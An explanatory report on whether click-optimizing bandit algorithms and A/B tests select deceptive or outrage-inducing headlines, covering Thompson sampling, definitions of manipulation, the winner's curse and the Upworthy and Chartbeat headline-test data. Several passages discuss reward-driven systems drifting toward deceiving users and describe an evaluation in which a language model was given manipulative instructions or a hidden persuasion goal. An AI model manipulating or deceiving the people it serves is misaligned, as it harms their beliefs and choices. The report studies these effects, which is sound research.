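# Can simple bandit optimizers find manipulative content without a model of the people they target?

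## What is a bandit optimizer, and what counts as manipulative content?

A bandit optimizer, or multi-armed bandit, is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a set of options, records the response to each choice, and shifts towards the options that have done best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, each with its own unknown odds. Websites use bandits to choose headlines, advertisements and page layouts. Bandits are also the simplest case of a wider worry about automated influence, which is that a system rewarded for people's responses will end up deceiving or inflaming them, even though nobody asked for that and the system has no model of a person.

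Suppose a news site has one article and four headlines for it, A to D. A counter records how often the site has shown each headline and how often a reader has clicked. Each headline is an arm, the four together are the candidate pool, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. In the first round the site shows each headline to 1,000 readers, and C comes out ahead with 20 clicks. Twenty is a small number, though, and C may owe part of its lead to luck. Giving C to every reader from now on would be pure exploitation, which takes the best reward known so far. Continuing to show the others is exploration, which gives up some clicks now for better information. A bandit mixes the two. Under the rule set out below, C would go to about 86 percent of the next 4,000 readers. These invented figures show how two rounds might run:

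| Headline | Shown, round 1 | Clicks | Shown, round 2 | Clicks | Click-through rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 120 | 1 | 0.98% |
| B | 1,000 | 12 | 270 | 5 | 1.34% |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 3,440 | 52 | 1.62% |
| D | 1,000 | 11 | 170 | 2 | 1.11% |

C did worse in round 2 than in round 1, so its lead has narrowed. In round 3 its share drops to a little under two thirds, and most of what it loses goes to B. Later clicks will push C's share back up if it really is the best of the four, or put B ahead if B is better.

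### Thompson sampling

The rule behind those shares is Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. It describes what the data say about each headline's click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that stands highest over the most plausible rates. Two parameters, α and β, fix its shape. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows. In the version that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, designed for Yahoo's front page, the basic steps are these:

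1. Give every headline a Beta(1, 1) distribution. This one is flat, so every click-through rate starts out equally plausible.
2. When a reader arrives, draw one random number from each headline's distribution.
3. Show the headline with the highest draw.
4. If the reader clicks, add 1 to that headline's α. If not, add 1 to its β. Leave the other headlines alone and go back to step 2.

In symbols, with r for the reward and x for the headline on show:

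$$\hat\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_k,\beta_k), \qquad x=\arg\max_k \hat\theta_k, \qquad (\alpha_x,\beta_x)\leftarrow(\alpha_x+r,\;\beta_x+1-r)$$

(Yahoo's traffic is too heavy for an update after every reader, so Mao and colleagues collect the clicks and update every five minutes.)

After round 1 above, C has a Beta(21, 981) distribution and B has Beta(13, 989). The distributions overlap, so a draw from B is sometimes higher than a draw from C, and B gets shown. The chance that a headline appears equals the probability, given the clicks so far, that it is the best one. Thompson sampling therefore needs no separate rule for exploration, and it explores options that are uncertain enough that they might still be the best. Russo and colleagues give the example of one arm with a 60 percent success rate over about a thousand tries, another with 40 percent over about a thousand, and a third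 with 40 percent over only a handful. Thompson sampling picks the third arm about 18 percent of the time and the second almost never. A greedy rule, which always picks the arm with the highest average, can get stuck on a poor arm after two lucky successes.

Regret is the gap between the reward from always showing the best arm and the reward the algorithm actually collects. For K arms and T showings, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound of order √(KT ln T) on Thompson sampling's expected regret. Dividing this bound by T shows that the average expected loss per showing shrinks towards zero as T grows. So with enough readers and stable click-through rates, the algorithm eventually shows the best headline in the pool, or one about as good, nearly all the time. How much better that headline is than the average one depends on how much the candidates differ.

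### A/B tests, contextual bandits and recommenders

Many publishers use a simpler method, the A/B test. The site splits readers evenly among the versions for a fixed period, then shows the winner to everyone else. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) uses data from Upworthy, an American publisher that tested headlines this way on thousands of articles between 2013 and 2015. For an article on gas drilling and New York's water supply, a plain headline about preserving the water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 showings. A headline that cast Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to catastrophic fracking drew 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate.

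The drawback of an A/B test is that the losing headlines keep their full share of readers until the test ends. At Yahoo the test ran for an article's first hour, which held about 24 percent of all impressions. In simulations built on Yahoo's traffic, Mao and colleagues found that the bandit collected 13.5 percent more clicks than the A/B procedure in the first hour and 3.7 percent more overall. The bandit can also respond when readers' tastes shift during the day, which a finished test cannot. But Ye and colleagues point out that a bandit with little traffic may settle on an inferior arm. Both methods favour whichever version draws the most clicks, so the large archives of past A/B tests are good evidence about what a bandit would find among the same versions.

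A plain bandit has only one click-through rate per story, averaged over all visitors, while a contextual bandit also uses information about the reader. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes each pairing of a reader and an article by a list of numbers, called features, which can include the reader's demographics and past activity. The algorithm learns a weight for each feature and predicts the chance of a click from the weighted sum. It can learn, for example, that a teenage boy is more likely to open a story about iPods than one about retirement plans.

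Social media recommenders go further and predict how each user will respond to each post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's published formula ranked tweets by a weighted sum of machine-learned probabilities that a given user would respond in various ways. The code that Twitter, now X, released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from Grok-1, according to PPC Land. Systems like these hold a great deal of information about individuals, so evidence about them applies to a plain bandit only where counting clicks could have produced the same result.

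### What "no model of people" excludes

The four-headline bandit stores eight numbers, an α and a β for each headline. None of them describes the headline's wording or a reader's age, mood, beliefs or history. The computation would be the same if the options were four button colours instead of headlines. If an angry headline wins on Monday, that result has no effect on Tuesday's article, because every headline starts again at Beta(1, 1).

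The phrase "without a model of the people they target" excludes less than it may seem to. A bandit can still use a Beta distribution, which is a statistical model of the average response to one headline. The people who write the headlines also know a lot about readers, and that knowledge shapes the pool the bandit chooses from. In one borderline case, Ye and colleagues trained a language model to predict click-through rates and fed its predictions to a bandit as if they were results from earlier showings. The bandit still only counts clicks, but its starting counts now carry information about which wording people tend to like, so it no longer fits the strict description.

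Having "no model of people" is also different from being "model-free", a technical term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. A model-free system learns which actions lead to reward without learning an explicit model of how its surroundings change in response. It may still use a large neural network that takes in everything a user has done, and that network may come to represent users implicitly, whereas a plain bandit contains no such representation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists model-free agents alongside language models as systems whose model of the world is often implicit and hard to inspect.

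### Attention, persuasion, outrage and manipulation

A click shows that a headline attracted attention, but not whether the reader found what the headline led them to expect. Clickbait gets clicks by promising more than the article delivers, or by withholding the one fact the reader wants. Click counts alone can't distinguish it from an honest headline on an interesting story. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving less credit for a click when the reader leaves the article quickly.

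Persuasion is a change in what somebody believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the word for any influence aimed at such a change, and they reserve "rational persuasion" for influence through facts and reasons that the target can examine. Either attention or persuasion can easily occur without the other. People click on articles that don't change their opinions, and a headline can change the opinion of somebody who scrolls past it.

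Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually aimed at a person or group. It is sometimes justified, and an accurate report of an injustice may enrage readers without tricking them. According to the philosopher Robert Noggle's long-standing account of manipulation, a manipulator tries to produce false beliefs, or emotions that do not suit the situation. On that account, a headline that provokes anger is suspect only when the anger is greater than the facts justify.

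In this report, manipulative content is content that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgment. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Every family has awkward cases. Guilt trips and nagging are hardly hidden and need not involve a trick, while graphic pictures of the damage from smoking work on the emotions and few people object to them. Trickery matters most for headlines, because a single line of text can easily mislead people but can't nag them much, as a long series of fundraising emails can. True statements can manipulate people too. Carroll and colleagues describe somebody who wants to keep you off a flight and tells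 you about real, recent plane crashes.

The number of clicks on the Yoko Ono headline doesn't measure whether it manipulated readers. The headline attracted attention and may have made some readers angry. To judge whether it also manipulated them, somebody has to read the article and check how far the headline exaggerated the claim about her and the coming catastrophe. Even then, people will disagree about borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers dispute where legitimate influence ends. Any count of manipulative headlines therefore depends on the rule used to classify them.

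### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and a bandit has no intentions towards its readers. Carroll and colleagues address this difficulty and describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions (incentives, intent, covertness and harm). A headline bandit scores very differently on each.

In their sense, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward. A bandit rewarded for clicks has an incentive to show a deceptive headline whenever it would draw more clicks than an honest one, even if the programmer never thought of deception. However, the bandit can show a deceptive headline only if somebody has put one in the pool.

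Intent requires more, because the system must behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. One definition the paper reviews, from its co-author Henry Ashton, requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. A bandit estimates how likely each headline is to get a click, but not whether the reader will come away with a false belief. One could therefore say, at a stretch, that it aims to get clicks, but not that it aims to deceive.

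Leaving intent out of the definition can make it too broad. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that does something covert and harmful while merely trying things out, and calling that accident manipulation seems too harsh. In a bandit, accidents are fairly easy to tell from patterns. The first few hundred showings of a deceptive headline are exploration. If the headline wins, the bandit shows it the next hundred thousand times because it draws clicks. If those clicks come from the deception, then the deception explains why readers keep seeing the headline, even though the bandit has no plan to deceive them.

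Covertness is harder to apply to a bandit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Few readers know that a site is testing headlines on them, so under a strict reading even an accurate headline might count as manipulative. That makes the definition a poor way to tell headlines apart. Harm is even harder to apply, because it requires a comparison with what the reader would have thought or done otherwise.

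Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case almost exactly like a bandit optimizer, an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's content and design and keeps those that increase some behaviour. One response, from Michael Klenk, counts influence as manipulative when its source is indifferent to whether it gives people good reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a Cardiff University essay on Klenk's view, points out that a website's design can serve a function that no individual intended. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) objects that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that much algorithmic curation has neither, and that the moral complaint therefore needs another basis. The dispute matters less for an empirical question, because whether a headline misleads people depends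 on the headline and its readers, regardless of whether an editor or an algorithm picked it.

Carroll and colleagues consider it plausible that simple incentives of this kind, which reward a system within a single step, explain part of the clickbait and angry content on social media. They add that supply and demand may explain some of it too. They also note that a system cannot make somebody addicted in one step. This limit applies to a bandit that collects its reward at each click, because it cannot plan to influence someone gradually over many steps.

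### Three tests

Whether bandits find manipulative content is really three questions, and different evidence answers each.

A selection test measures whether trial and error finds versions that really perform better. The winner always looks good in the test itself, partly because luck helped it win, so it should be judged by how it performs with new readers.

A content test checks whether the better versions are manipulative. This requires comparing winners with losers from the same pool. If the writers supplied mostly angry headlines, many winners could be angry even if anger didn't help them win.

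An effect test measures whether the winning versions change what people believe or what they do beyond the click. Larger claims, such as the claim that recommenders reshape their users' preferences, depend on this kind of evidence.

A content test may not reliably stand in for an effect test, even though reading headlines is much easier than following readers. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and made choices with real consequences. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal without that instruction.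 The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

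## How much can trial and error gain in principle?

The gain from a bandit or an A/B test depends on how much the versions in its pool differ and how much chance affects the counts. A short formula combines the two to give a rough estimate of the gain for any pool.

### A formula for the gain

Imagine all the headlines an editor might have written for one article. Each has a true click-through rate, the rate it would reach if every possible reader saw it. Assume that these true rates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and call their standard deviation τ, the spread of true effects. The site takes k of the headlines, shows each to the same number of readers and keeps the one with the highest measured rate. Its expected gain over a headline picked at random is

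$$\text{expected gain}=m_k\times\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Each measured rate equals the true rate plus a chance error, because the readers who happened to see a headline may have been unusually keen or unusually reluctant to click. The standard deviation of this error is s, the sampling error.
2. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). They always look more spread out than the true rates are.
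3. The highest of k measured rates lies, on average, m_k of these standard deviations above the mean. To get m_k, draw k numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keep the largest, and average the result over many repetitions. It comes to 0.56 for two versions, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.
4. Only part of that lead is real. On average the real part is τ²/(τ² + s²), the fraction of the variation in measured rates that comes from true differences. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, use the same fraction to turn a test result into a best estimate. Multiplying the apparent lead, m_k√(τ² + s²), by this fraction gives the formula.

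In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) derived the result for two versions, where m₂ is exactly 1/√π. If the test had no noise, s would be zero and the gain would be m_k × τ, which no algorithm can beat on average with the same pool. Writing more headlines raises this limit only slowly, since going from four to a hundred multiplies m_k by about 2.4.

### Four headlines at Upworthy's scale

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks across 150,817 arms. That is an average of about 3,570 views and 54 clicks per arm, a click-through rate of 1.52 percent. Chance alone makes a count of 54 vary by roughly its square root, about 7 clicks, so the sampling error of an average arm's rate is a little over 13 percent of the rate.

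The spread of true rates is harder to know. Suppose it is 20 percent of the average rate, which is purely an assumption. Then √(τ² + s²) is about 24 percent, and the best of four headlines looks about 25 percent better than average (1.03 × 24). Just under 70 percent of that lead is real, so the winner's true rate is about 17 percent above average. Over the next 100,000 views, it would collect about 1,780 clicks, compared with 1,520 for an average headline. An editor who assumed the whole lead was real would expect about 1,900.

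Other assumptions about the spread give very different answers:

| Assumed spread of true rates | How much better the winner looks | How much better it really is | Gain if the test had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 17% | 21% |
| 40% | 43% | 39% | 41% |

A winner that looks 15 percent better than average may be no better at all, and there is no way to tell from its own test alone. But a publisher with many past tests can estimate τ² by measuring how much the rates vary within each test and subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce.

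### The winner's curse

The gap between 25 percent and 17 percent is the winner's curse, the part of the lead that came from luck. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the error. One compares the winner's measured rate with its own true rate, and in the example this error averages 7.7 percent of the average click rate. The other compares the winner's measured rate with the true rate of the best headline in the pool, and it averages 4.2 percent. The difference between the two, 3.5 percent, is regret, which arises because the test sometimes keeps the wrong headline.

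Only the regret harms the site. A bandit can choose the best arm without an accurate estimate of how good it is. When all the arms have had the same number of views, correcting their rates for luck doesn't change their order. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected averages limited regret best. The winner's curse misleads people who read the results afterwards, including anyone who uses published tests to learn how powerful a kind of message is.

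Web design provides an extreme case. In 2023 Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that changing elements of a web page from square to rounded raised the click-through rate by 55 percent. Their test had 919 visits, with about 32 clicks for the square version and 53 for the rounded one. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three large websites with 1.9 to 2.9 million users each. They measured increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none of which they could distinguish from zero. The buttons and visitors differed from those in the original test, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that if the true effect were 2 percent, a test as small as the original that reached statistical significance would exaggerate it by a factor of about 28.

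According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the bias typically grows with the noise and with the threshold a result must pass, and shrinks as the true effect grows. A clickbait headline that really doubled the click rate would therefore need little correction, while small reported advantages for a particular emotional tone need much more.

### How many views a test needs

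Kohavi and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for the size of a test:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here n is the number of people who see each version, σ is the standard deviation of the response from one person to the next, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the true difference is δ, a test of this size has an 80 percent chance of finding it statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. For clicks, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the click-through rate. At a rate of 1.4 percent, close to the average in Upworthy's headline tests, a 10 percent difference is 0.14 percentage points:

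$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.014\times0.986}{0.0014^2}\approx113{,}000$$

The average Upworthy arm had 3,570 views, about a thirtieth of that number. With so few views per arm, a test is as reliable only for differences of about 54 percent or more.

Tests of this size can still be useful, because an optimizer doesn't have to prove that one headline is better than another. If two headlines are equally good, a site loses nothing by treating one of them as the winner. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize significance tests for ignoring both the size of an effect and the loss from missing it.

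Feit and Berman estimate the gain from testing using data from 2,101 past website tests. On average 68 percent of visitors clicked, and the spread between versions was about 3 percentage points. For a page with 100,000 visitors and two versions, choosing a version at random would yield 68,000 expected clicks. Always knowing the better version would yield 69,693, only about 2.5 percent more. The standard rule requires testing each version on 18,468 people to detect a 2 percent difference. Testing each on only 2,284 yields more clicks overall, because more visitors remain to see the winner. This smaller test captures 91 percent of the possible gain. It picks the worse version 10 percent of the time, but mostly when the two are nearly equal.

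The same reasoning applies to a deceptive headline. Suppose one of four headlines misleads readers and therefore draws 20 percent more clicks than each of the other three, which draw equal numbers. With 3,570 views each, the misleading headline wins about 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if it had no advantage. With ten times as many views, it would win almost every time. If the advantage is only 5 percent, it wins about 35 percent of the smaller tests. A single test can therefore easily miss a misleading headline that works. But over thousands of articles, even a 5 percent advantage would make such headlines clearly more common among the winners than among all the headlines tested.

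Rare outcomes are much harder to test, because the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/p when p is small. If one visitor in a thousand buys something, detecting a 10 percent difference in purchases takes about 1.6 million visitors per version. At one in ten thousand, it takes 16 million. Even the large sites that Kohavi and colleagues used did not have enough users to evaluate purchases or revenue. Rare outcomes also make it harder to pick the best version. With 3,570 views per version and one purchase per thousand views, each version would record three or four purchases. If the true purchase rates again varied by 20 percent, the version with the most purchases out of four would look nearly 60 percent better than average but would really be about 7 percent better.

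Measuring outcomes in money adds a further problem, because a few people spend a great deal. In the display advertising data that Feit and Berman use, sales averaged about $10 per person with a standard deviation of about $104. Detecting a difference of 19 cents, roughly what separates a worthless campaign from one that pays for itself, would take 4.8 million people in each group. They calculate that a company interested only in profit could test on 11,391 people per group. But this figure assumes a spread of $4.40 in average sales per person, which they took from differences in baseline sales between five experiments because their source did not report the advertisements' effects. If the true spread were only 19 cents, the smaller test would capture about a fifth of the available gain.

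Votes are common but hard to change. When a candidate has about half the vote, detecting a shift of half a percentage point takes about 160,000 voters per version of a message, and detecting a tenth of a point takes 4 million. The ballot is also secret, and voting day comes too late for the campaign to change its messages. In practice, an optimizer has to use clicks, donations or survey answers instead.

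### What adaptive allocation changes

A bandit's gain over a fixed test can be small. In Feit and Berman's website example, Thompson sampling would collect 69,672 clicks, 136 more than their best fixed test. Thompson sampling can recover when early results favour the wrong page, whereas the choice made after a fixed test is final. A bandit's advantage grows with the number of versions. In long simulated runs on Upworthy's headlines, the language-model-assisted bandit of Ye and colleagues collected 4 to 5 percent more clicks than a fixed test and 2 to 3 percent more than a plain bandit. The plain bandit therefore collected about 2 percent more than the fixed test.

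A bandit doesn't make each click less noisy, but it shows the leading candidates more often and so measures them more precisely. It still can't do better than the best candidate in the pool. In the Upworthy example, a fixed test gained about 17 percent and perfect knowledge of the click rates would have gained about 21, so adaptive allocation could add at most 4 points to the winner's real advantage. Adaptive allocation also leaves less reliable records of the losers. A candidate that has bad luck early is shown less often afterward, so its recorded rate may stay too low. Data from evenly split tests are therefore better for finding out whether angry headlines do better than calm ones.

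Changing conditions can mislead a bandit even when there is no bad luck. Suppose that readers click twice as often in the morning as in the afternoon, and that headline A is better than headline B at both times. The bandit splits the morning's 10,000 readers evenly. A comes out ahead, so Thompson sampling gives it about 77 percent of the afternoon's readers:

| Headline | Shown, morning | Clicks | Shown, afternoon | Clicks | Overall rate |
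|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 100 | 7,700 | 77 | 1.39% |
| B | 5,000 | 90 | 2,300 | 21 | 1.52% |

B now has the higher overall rate, because more of its showings came in the morning, when everyone clicked more. Thompson sampling would give B about three quarters of the next readers, although A did better in both periods. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An even split prevents the error, since both headlines get the same mix of readers. A bandit can reduce it by comparing headlines only within the same period, or by giving old clicks less weight.

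A fixed test also has trouble with change, because it measures only the readers present during the test. Matias and colleagues report that Upworthy's staff believed their audience could differ a lot from one test to the next. A widely shared article about a celebrity could fill the site with that person's admirers for a day. At Yahoo, Mao and colleagues found that the click rates of headlines that won the first-hour test differed by 12 percent, on average, between that hour and the rest of the article's life. Part of this difference is presumably the winner's curse, and part must come from real changes in the audience and the news, but we can't tell from the average how much each contributes.

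### Thin and fat tails

With a fixed number of views, testing more headlines can increase the real gain, but only up to a point. A four-headline test at Upworthy's scale uses about 14,300 views in all. If the spread of true rates is 20 percent, the formula gives a real gain of about 17 percent. Dividing the same views among ten headlines raises the real gain to about 21 percent, even though each measured rate is noisier and the winner would look 45 percent better than average. Dividing them among twenty brings no further gain, because the extra noise cancels the benefit of the extra choice.

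This calculation assumes a normal distribution, which has thin tails, so versions far from the average are very rare. In a fat-tailed distribution, most versions are much alike and a few are enormously better or worse. The tail coefficient, α, measures how fat the tails are. The chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x to the power −α, so a smaller α means fatter tails. An effect twice as large is an eighth as common if α is 3, but a little under half as common if α is 1.15.

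Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early version of a paper that appeared in 2020 as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, work out what this means for a company that has many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. The average idea is slightly harmful, so without evidence the company would leave its product alone. Suppose that it tests an idea on n users and adopts it only if the measured effect is several standard errors above zero. The standard error shrinks with √n, so the smallest effect the company reliably catches is c/√n for some constant c. Adding up the value of all the effects δ above that threshold gives the value of the test:

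$$f(n)\;\propto\;\int_{c/\sqrt n}^{\infty}\delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta\;\propto\;n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1 and each further user adds less than the one before. The company should test every idea on a small sample, because even a crude test detects the very large successes, which account for most of the value. If α is above 3, the first few users add almost nothing, because so little evidence can't overcome the initial presumption that an idea doesn't work. If few users are available, the company should test only some promising ideas, each on a larger sample.

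Unlike in this setting, candidate headlines usually start equal, with no established version to beat. Short tests are then worthwhile even with thin tails, because the gain formula rises steeply as soon as n is above zero. Fat tails matter for headlines mainly because they make extra candidates more valuable. With a normal distribution, going from 4 to 40 candidates roughly doubles the true lead of the best one. With α = 1.15, a tenfold increase would multiply that lead by about seven. If a pool occasionally contained an outrageous headline that far outperformed the rest, a bandit could find it with very little testing.

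Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 tests on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with an average of 19 million users each. Their main measure was the success rate, the share of a user's searches that found what the user was looking for. The typical change had a tiny effect, and half of the measured effects fell within a band 0.036 percent wide. The largest effect, at 1.5 percent, was about 24 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Azevedo and colleagues estimated α at 1.15 for the success rate and between 0.8 and 1.3 for three other short-term measures. According to their model, a test with 1 million users would keep 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. Spreading the same users over 20 percent more ideas would increase the total gain by about 18 percent, provided the extra ideas were as good as the ones already tested.

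*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* attributes 74.8 percent of Bing's historical gains to the top 2 percent of ideas. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers have also found fat-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay.

These estimates can't be applied directly to headlines. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing, particularly to smaller and newer products. They also excluded experiments that tested several versions of one idea, which are the most similar to headline tests. Technical faults in a few experiments can create false outliers that make the tails look fatter than they are, although the researchers removed every test with visible signs of a problem.

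For two measures of long-run Bing use, the estimates of α were close to 4, on the thin-tailed side of the cut-off. These estimates are weak evidence, because the measured changes varied by about as much as sampling error alone would produce. Even with 19 million users per test, it was hard to tell an idea that kept people coming back from one that made no difference.

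## How much do headline tests gain, and do winners win again?

The examples so far have assumed a spread of true click rates. Two large collections of real headline tests, one from Upworthy and one from the analytics company Chartbeat, show how much headlines' click rates differ in practice. Publishers ran several thousand of the Chartbeat tests more than once, so we can also check whether the same headline won again.

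### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy ran 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, averaging between four and five arms each. Each arm was a "package" of a headline, an image and sometimes a line of text. When a visitor loaded a page, the site picked one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. The site counted visitors even if they never scrolled far enough to see the package. This lowered every package's click rate in about the same proportion, so comparisons within a test stayed fair, but fewer clicks made them noisier.

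Editors watched the results of each test come in and stopped it when they felt they had seen enough, so an early lead due to chance could end a test. Nobody calculated in advance how many visitors a test needed. Matias and colleagues describe a dashboard with the views and clicks for each package and a score labelled "significance", which had little to do with statistical significance. The score compared a package with packages from earlier tests on the same pages, and the engineers kept changing the formula. If editors disliked the result, they could revise the packages and test again.

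Editors sometimes published a package other than the best performer. The archive's "winner" column therefore shows what an editor chose, and only the click counts show what a bandit would have favoured. Editors also influenced the candidate pool by rejecting some packages before testing. These are among the 78,232 packages in the archive that never entered a comparison.

### The randomization fault

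After the archive came out, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson told its creators that in some tests one package had many more views than another, which shouldn't happen when a site assigns visitors evenly at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues, in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024), traced the imbalance to tests that ran between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. They advise researchers to leave these 7,004 tests, 22 percent of the archive, out of any causal analysis.

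The likely cause is a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages so that a busy site can deliver them quickly. Upworthy's software was still choosing packages at random, but the cache probably saved a page with one package and gave that copy to everyone until it expired, then did the same with the next package. Suppose headline A was on the saved page while a popular celebrity story was bringing in eager readers, and headline B replaced it an hour later, after they had left. A would get more clicks even if the two headlines were equally good.

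Seven research teams had already published causal findings based on the archive. Matias reports that they repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and that none of the findings materially changed. One team, which had studied the wording of headlines in 22,743 tests, got nearly identical results. That makes sense, because about 25,500 sound tests remained and there is no reason to think the cache favoured one style of headline over another. The fault matters more for any single test from those months, and for estimates of how much true effects vary, because it would make equally good headlines seem to perform differently.

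### Chartbeat's bandit

Upworthy used A/B tests, but Chartbeat sells publishers headline tests that use a bandit algorithm, Thompson sampling, according to its *Thompson Sampling Methodology*. Once a test ends, the whole audience sees the winning headline. Parse.ly, another newsroom tool, uses the same rule.

Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, started with 1,023,996 Chartbeat tests run on 1,314 websites between April 2015 and April 2020. They removed tests that were in other languages, included a headline with no clicks, had unusually short or long texts, or had no confident winner. This left 140,918 tests on 293 websites, about 14 percent of the original tests. Nearly three quarters of them compared two headlines.

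A headline's lift is its click-through rate divided by the average rate of the headlines in the same test. The median winner had a lift of 1.23, or 23 percent more clicks per showing than the average. In a two-headline test, the loser's lift would then be 0.77, so the winner's click rate would be about 60 percent higher than the loser's. Only 0.5 percent of winners had a lift above 2. That figure slightly understates how often a headline far outperforms its rivals, because a lift above 2 is impossible with two headlines. Even a winner with ten times the loser's click rate would have a lift of only 1.82. Among the tests with three or more headlines, about 2 percent of winners must have had a lift above 2.

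### Why 23 percent is too high

Hagar and colleagues kept only tests in which Chartbeat's system reported 95 percent confidence that one headline was better, because they wanted clear results for training a predictor. But a small test reaches that confidence only when the measured difference is large, so the filter removes small leads and keeps large ones, whether they are real or due to chance.

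The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an imaginary set of two-headline tests. Suppose that each headline gets about 54 clicks, the Upworthy average, and that true click rates follow a normal distribution. A test then reaches 95 percent confidence only if the winner's measured lift is about 1.16 or more. The table shows what happens to the tests that pass, including how often the same headline would win again in a second test of the same size:

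| Assumed spread of true rates | Tests that pass | Median winner's measured lift | Its real lift, on average | Same winner in a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.19 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.20 | 1.07 | 74% |
| 20% | 35% | 1.23 | 1.16 | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 1.31 | 1.28 | 96% |

Even if headlines made no difference, a tenth of the tests would pass the filter, and the median winner among them would look 19 percent better than average. A median lift of 1.23 after filtering is therefore weak evidence of how much the winners really gained.

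A bandit could exaggerate the lift further in two ways. It checks its confidence repeatedly and stops once that confidence is high enough, which tends to happen when the leading headline has been lucky. It also tends to leave an unlucky loser's recorded rate too low, which lowers the average used to calculate the winner's lift.

Chartbeat also has a looser standard, called soft convergence, under which it picks a headline once it is confident that no other headline beats it by more than 25 percent. With these less clear-cut tests included, Hagar and colleagues found a median lift of 19 percent. This is a fairer description of what publishers see on their screens, but as a measured lift it still includes the winner's luck. To find the real gain, someone would have to measure the winners again with new readers.

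### When publishers repeat a test

Hagar and colleagues found 4,698 cases in which publishers repeated a test with the same set of headlines and at least one run reached 95 percent confidence. Some publishers may have wanted to check a result, and some repeats ran on different websites owned by the same company, such as a chain of local news sites. A case counted as a success only if every run had the same winner.

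| Headlines in the test | Repeats with the same winner | Expected by chance with two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 33% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 25% |

These results rule out the table's 0 percent row. Some headlines really are better than others, and the bandit tends to find them. Winners of four-headline tests win again less often than winners of two-headline tests, mainly because they compete against more headlines. Relative to chance, they do at least as well as the two-headline winners.

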